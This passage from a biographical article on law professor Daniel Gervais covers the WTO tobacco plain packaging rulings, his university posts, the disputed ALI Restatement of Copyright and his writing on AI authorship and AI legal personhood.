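On 28 June 2018, a WTO panel ruled for Australia against complaints by Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia. Ukraine had also brought a complaint but dropped it. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed, and the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest tribunal, upheld the result on 9 June 2020.

One argument was that plain packaging weakened the rights in Article 16.1, which lets the owner of a registered trademark stop others from using similar signs where confusion is likely. If smokers no longer saw a logo on packs, they would gradually stop associating it with the brand, and the owner would find it harder to prove confusion when somebody put a similar logo on, for example, a cigarette lighter. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument in *Australia* (2020). Article 16.1 requires a country to let owners act against confusing uses when they occur,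 but not to preserve market conditions in which they will occur. It also gives owners no right to use their own marks.

The Appellate Body reached this conclusion by reading the text of Article 16.1 first and then the provisions around it, as the Vienna Convention prescribes. It agreed with the panel that Article 20 supported Australia's reading. If Article 16.1 already guaranteed some minimum use of a trademark, a separate rule on when governments may burden that use could be largely redundant. This reasoning does not undermine the argument that TobaccoTactics quotes from Gervais's opinion, because that argument rested on Article 20.

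Both sides agreed that, under Article 20, the complaining countries had to show that special requirements existed and encumbered the use of trademarks. They disagreed about who had to prove that the encumbrance was unjustifiable, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Panel On Australia's Tobacco Plain Packaging*. The panel put that burden on the complaining countries as well. It then considered how far the measures restricted trademarks, Australia's reasons for them, and whether those reasons sufficiently supported the restriction.

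The complainants failed to show that they did not. The WTO's case summary, *Australia*, records that the Appellate Body upheld this finding. The Appellate Body also held that a panel need not examine alternative measures to decide whether an encumbrance is unjustifiable. This makes Article 20 easier for governments to satisfy than a rule that allowed only the least restrictive effective policy.

The rulings were consistent with two of Gervais's points. Plain packaging encumbered trademarks through special requirements, so Article 20 applied, and the outcome depended on whether those requirements were justified. But the rulings rejected his view that the government carries the burden of proof. The treatise's sentence about ignoring the balance is also hard to reconcile with the rulings, since the panel weighed the trademark owners' interests against public health and Australia won.

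His prediction of incompatibility is harder to judge, because it applied only if a government failed to justify its measure. Australia might well have won even with the burden that Gervais assigned to it. Under a separate WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, the panel found that the evidence as a whole supported the view that the measures helped to reduce smoking. The WTO Appellate Body left that conclusion in place, although a majority faulted the panel for relying on two statistical tests without first letting the parties comment. A strict reader of the 2010 opinion could still object that the measures only contributed to their objective and did not achieve it. But almost no tobacco policy would pass on that reading, because none is likely to achieve its objective alone.

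The panel also gave weight to guidelines that governments adopted in 2008 under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. No drafting history of TRIPS could have contained these guidelines, because the negotiations had ended more than a decade earlier. The Dominican Republic and Honduras appealed the Article 20 finding but failed to overturn it.

Intellectual Property Watch published the view that the challenge's failure in 2018 was "predictable and correct", with a warning that the Appellate Body could still depart from the panel on many points. After the appeal, the McCabe Centre, a public health law organization that supports plain packaging, called the result a major victory that decisively rejected some of the most common arguments against such laws. That assessment is fair for the claim that trademark owners have a right to use their marks, but Article 20 still applies to packaging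 laws, and a complaining country could win against a government with weaker reasons than Australia's.

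## University posts, professional bodies and the move into AI law

While teaching at Ottawa and Vanderbilt, Gervais edited a journal, led an association of intellectual property teachers and held part-time chairs in Europe. He also spent a decade helping write the American Law Institute's summary of US copyright law, a project that 23 participants left in protest as it was ending.

### Ottawa and Vanderbilt

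The University of Ottawa teaches civil law and common law in separate sections, each with its own dean. Gervais trained in Quebec, which uses civil law, but he joined the Common Law Section, which had about 1,300 students. He started as an associate professor in 2001 and became a full professor in 2005, according to his CV, or in 2004, according to Academia Europaea. He also held a named professorship in intellectual property and, from 2006, a University Research Chair. In 2005 he won an Ontario research award, and according to his CV, his was the only one of the 64 awarded in that round to go to a law professor. He and his colleague Elizabeth Judge wrote a textbook on Canadian intellectual property law, which had grown to 1,223 pages by its second edition.

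He spent much of his time at Ottawa on administration. He was associate dean for research from 2003 to 2006 and for academic affairs from 2006 to 2007. He was twice acting dean of the section, from February to July 2006 and from September 2007 to July 2008, a total of 16 months by his count. Academia Europaea mentions only the longer period and describes him as acting dean of the whole Faculty of Law, but the civil law section had its own dean.

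Vanderbilt hired him in 2008 as a full professor and director of its Intellectual Property Program. Since 2010 he has also directed or co-directed the LL.M. program, a one-year master's degree taken mainly by lawyers who trained abroad. He has been faculty adviser to the school's student-edited journal on entertainment and technology law since 2009. Outside the law school, he sat in the faculty senate and oversaw the grievance procedure for promotion and tenure.

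He held the FedEx Research Professorship in 2011–2012 and then received the Milton R. Underwood Chair in Law, one of several chairs named after a Houston banker and Vanderbilt graduate. Renshaw's article for the law school, *Please be seated!*, lists Gervais among three professors appointed to endowed chairs in fall 2017, but Gervais's CV dates the appointment to 2015. The law school's date is probably more reliable because the school made the appointment, unless the CV date refers to an earlier decision that the school announced late.

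He still holds these posts. Vanderbilt Law School's *Who We Are* lists him as program director, holder of the Underwood Chair and co-director of the LL.M. program. It also lists him as Professor of French, presumably the courtesy (secondary) appointment in the College of Arts and Science listed on his CV.

### Journals, associations and European chairs

Gervais was editor-in-chief of the peer-reviewed *Journal of World Intellectual Property*, by his own dating from 2008 to 2017. He seems to have stepped down late in 2017, because *Daniel Gervais professor of Information Law* (2017), a University of Amsterdam notice from that October, still describes him as editor.

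In 2011 Gervais joined the executive committee of ATRIP, an international association of intellectual property teachers and researchers, and he was its president from 2017 to 2019. From 2012 to 2014 he chaired the American Bar Association's committee on international copyright laws and treaties. He has also decided domain name disputes for WIPO's arbitration centre, where a trademark owner can ask a panelist to take a web address from someone who registered it in bad faith.

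Gervais was elected to Academia Europaea in 2012, becoming its first North American law professor, according to Renshaw. The American Law Institute gave him a drafting job in 2014, and he became a member in 2015.

The University of Amsterdam appointed Gervais professor of information law on 4 July 2017. The part-time research post covered better intellectual property rules for the information society, especially in the European Union, and the way trade and investment agreements restrict what governments can do to encourage innovation at home. The second subject is close to the question in the plain packaging dispute. Vanderbilt Law School described the chair as a two-year appointment, but Gervais's CV of about 2021 still lists it as current, so Amsterdam evidently renewed it. From 2019 to 2021 he was also a "Professor II" at the University of Oslo, the Norwegian title for a part-time professor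 whose main job is elsewhere.

### Copyright reform

His views on copyright reform do not consistently favour owners or users. In 2012 he gave evidence for the Authors Guild, but in January of that year he also sided with protesters against two anti-piracy bills in Congress. According to Vanderbilt University's news service, he said the bills, as written, threatened the rights of internet companies and consumers. On 16 May 2013 he told Congress that the US copyright system needed "a comprehensive review and modernization".

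His fullest reform proposal is the book *(Re)structuring Copyright* (2017, revised 2019), in which he argues for rebuilding international copyright law as a whole rather than just adding exceptions or new rights. The existing treaties were written for a market in which a fairly small number of producers sell copies to a large public. Many works now exist only in electronic form, and their users also alter them and publish the results. The Berne Convention is the obvious place to begin, and Gervais titled a 2019 book chapter "Towards A New Berne Convention". But changing that treaty requires the agreement of all its members, and governments have not revised its main text since 1971. The book is therefore more useful for judging smaller reforms than as a plan that anyone is likely to carry out soon.

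### The Restatement of Copyright

In 2014 the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of about 4,800 judges, lawyers and academics, chose the drafters, called reporters, for its first Restatement of copyright law. Christopher Sprigman of New York University was lead reporter, and Gervais was an associate reporter with Lydia Loren, Anthony Reese and Molly Van Houweling. The ALI's Restatements summarize a field of US law for judges, who need not follow them. Each section opens with a rule in bold type, called the black letter, followed by comments explaining the rule and notes on the sources.

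A section becomes the ALI's official position in three stages:

1. The reporters send a preliminary draft to Advisers, who are experts chosen by the ALI, to Liaisons from interested organizations, and to a group of ALI members who have volunteered. These people comment in writing and at a day-long meeting.
2. The reporters revise the draft and take it to the ALI's Council of about 65 members, which has to approve each section.
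3. They revise it again for the annual meeting, where any member may propose an amendment and the members present vote.

The copyright project took 83 sections through these stages in ten years. *Restating Copyright*, by Sprigman, Gervais and colleagues, counts more than 250 substantive written comments and 13 substantive motions to amend at annual meetings. The reporters accepted two of the motions and settled four by offering different wording. They opposed six, and the members voted all six down. The mover withdrew the remaining motion.

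People outside the team can't tell which sections of the Restatement are Gervais's. In NYU Law's *Christopher Jon Sprigman talks about leading ALI’s first-ever Restatement of copyright law*, Sprigman says that one reporter might write most of a first draft, but all five then edited it together in video calls nearly every week.

#### The dispute over restating a statute

Many objections to the copyright Restatement arose because US copyright law rests on a statute, the Copyright Act of 1976, while most Restatements cover law that judges made case by case. Karyn Temple, then head of the US Copyright Office, told the ALI in 2018 that its draft "appears to create a pseudo-version of the Copyright Act". The head of the Patent and Trademark Office warned of confusion, and in 2019 five members of Congress wrote that courts should rely on the statute and its legislative history. They worried that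 a judge might apply the ALI's paraphrase instead of the words Congress enacted.

The reporters answered that the Act leaves out a great deal. It has no instructions for deciding whether a defendant copied too much, and almost nothing on when one company is liable for infringement by another. Judges invented fair use about a century before Congress put it into the statute, and Congress left them free to keep developing it. Where the Act is detailed, as on compulsory music licences, the Restatement mostly does not cover the subject. Wood (2026), the ALI's director, added that earlier Restatements had also dealt with federal statutes, including the trademark statute.

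That is a good answer to the claim that nobody should restate a statutory field, but a weaker one to the objection of Shyam Balganesh, Jane Ginsburg, Peter Menell and David Nimmer, four copyright scholars who resigned as Advisers. In their letter, published with that of Arato, Cendali and colleagues (2025), they accept that a statute can be restated if the drafters treat the work as interpretation and keep to one method. They accuse the reporters of rewording the Act for strategic reasons and of using its legislative history only when it suited them. They also argue that the earlier Restatements were different because statutes were one part of a larger body of judge-made law.

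One disputed passage concerns "fixation", the rule that a work must exist in some lasting form before copyright protects it. The Act requires a form stable enough to last for "more than transitory duration" but doesn't define how long that is. The Restatement suggests that a copy qualifies if it lasts long enough for "enjoyment, exploitation, or other non-fleeting use". The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, objected that this test appears nowhere in the statute, the legislative history or any judgment. Explaining a vague phrase requires other words, so new wording isn't a fault in itself, but if no court had used this test, the reporters were proposing a new rule. The ALI's definition of a Restatement allows for that, since it includes law as it "might appropriately be stated by a court".

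#### Fair use and the charge of bias

Copyright owners' more practical complaint was that the reporters gave too much space to unusual decisions that limit protection, which defendants could then cite against them. They had distrusted Sprigman since 2014, when he wrote in a memo that copyright law was in a "bad state" and that a Restatement could help shape it. On fair use, they objected that the text relies too heavily on *Authors Guild v. Google*, a book-scanning case that the court itself had described as testing the boundaries of the doctrine.

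Gervais had given evidence for the Authors Guild, which lost that case. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Guild, signed the letter resigning from the ALI project that he had helped to write. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property (2026) later put it to the ALI that the reporters "all represent a particular view of copyright", but that description fits Gervais badly. He had worked for licensing bodies for years, and he joined the Copyright Clearance Center's board while the fair use section was still in draft. Any bias from that seat would have favoured paid licences. He was one of five reporters, though, and the complaint was mainly about Sprigman.

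#### Resignations and approval

The critics also disliked the procedure. After the first few years, the reporters stopped bringing revised drafts back to the Advisers' meeting and sent them straight to the Council. Advisers still received the new drafts and could comment in writing, but they could no longer argue about the changes face to face. Advisers who were not ALI members also could not propose amendments at the annual meeting.

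In May 2025 some of them asked for a disclaimer stating that the text did not represent the views of many participants. The ALI declined, as it had in 2021, and they resigned. The American Bar Association's intellectual property section also withdrew. The senators wrote that over a third of the participants had left, whereas Wood put it at 23 out of more than 180. The figures differ mostly because Wood's total includes more than 120 ALI members who had volunteered to comment. Most of the resignations came from the Advisers and Liaisons. Only 54 people ever served as Advisers, alongside a handful of Liaisons, so the senators' figure is about right for those specialists but too high for the project as a whole.

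Sprigman said that some of those who resigned had never sent the reporters a comment. That can't be true of the four scholars, whose letter lists dozens of submissions going back to 2015. He discusses the more active critics separately and maintains that the team considered everything they sent, but the team could have considered their objections and still rejected nearly all of them.

ALI members approved the last 13 sections on 20 May 2025 in a voice vote, and the reporters heard no votes against. Gervais (2025) wrote online the next day that he was "proud, relieved and happy". The vote shows that the membership trusted the process. It is weaker evidence that the sections are right on points such as fixation, because most ALI members don't specialize in copyright. The senators asked what share of members knew the subject, but Wood gave no figure in her reply. Judges will have to check the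 disputed sections against the Act and the cases. Wood describes the Restatement as a secondary source, so she would presumably want them to do this.

### Machine authorship and AI

Gervais published an article in 1991 on whether a computer that produces a work is a tool, an assistant or an autonomous creator. Gervais (2020) returned to the question nearly thirty years later in *The Machine as Author*, arguing that copyright requires creative choices by a human being, the standard he had defended in "Feist Goes Global". He proposes that courts ask what caused the choices that make a text or picture seem original. A photographer who arranges the pose and the light, then sets a timer, has still made the choices. When a machine makes them in ways that nobody could predict from its code or instructions, it has crossed what he calls the autonomy threshold, and anyone may use the result. If a person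 and a machine both contributed, the court should filter out the machine's part.

The legal scholar Robert Denicola called the line between computer-assisted and computer-generated works "elusive". Gervais replies that courts already filter out material an author has borrowed from older works. But in those cases the older work usually exists separately, so the judge can compare it with the new one. When a musician and a program take turns revising a song, the judge can't make that comparison unless the musician kept records.

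American law now follows his basic rule. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of an image, so the case did not settle how much a person must contribute. The Copyright Office decides that case by case. Gervais explained in a 2025 radio interview (Hight, in *If AI in music sounds like sci-fi*) that the office asks applicants whether they used AI and has them describe the steps.

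In November 2020 Gervais, Bernt Hugenholtz and João Quintais completed a study for the European Commission, which found no immediate need to change European copyright or patent law because of AI. According to Gervais's CV, the Commission adopted the main conclusions in a policy plan issued the same day.

Gervais and Nay (2023) discuss AI systems as legal persons in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, an article in *Science*. John Nay was then at Stanford's centre for legal informatics. Some American laws may already allow a limited liability company with no human members, which an AI system could run. Gervais and Nay would rather bring such systems into the legal order than try to ban them, because a company can be tracked and sued. They also want developers to train AI systems to follow the law, and to use other AI systems to monitor them. Suing a company with no assets does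 little good, so their idea would probably need compulsory insurance or capital as well. The idea also weakens one of Gervais's arguments from 2020, that machines should not get copyright because they cannot be held liable for libel. His argument about human choices does not depend on liability.

He has since written fiction about these questions. *Forever*, the first novel of a planned trilogy, is set partly in Nashville's music industry in 2035, and he assigns it in his course on AI and the law because there are still few cases to teach from. In the same interview he said that early rulings were treating much AI training as fair use, but that the music industry's lawsuits might end differently. He thought the big record labels might settle for shares in AI companies, as they had with Spotify, and he worried about whether songwriters and performers would receive any of the money.
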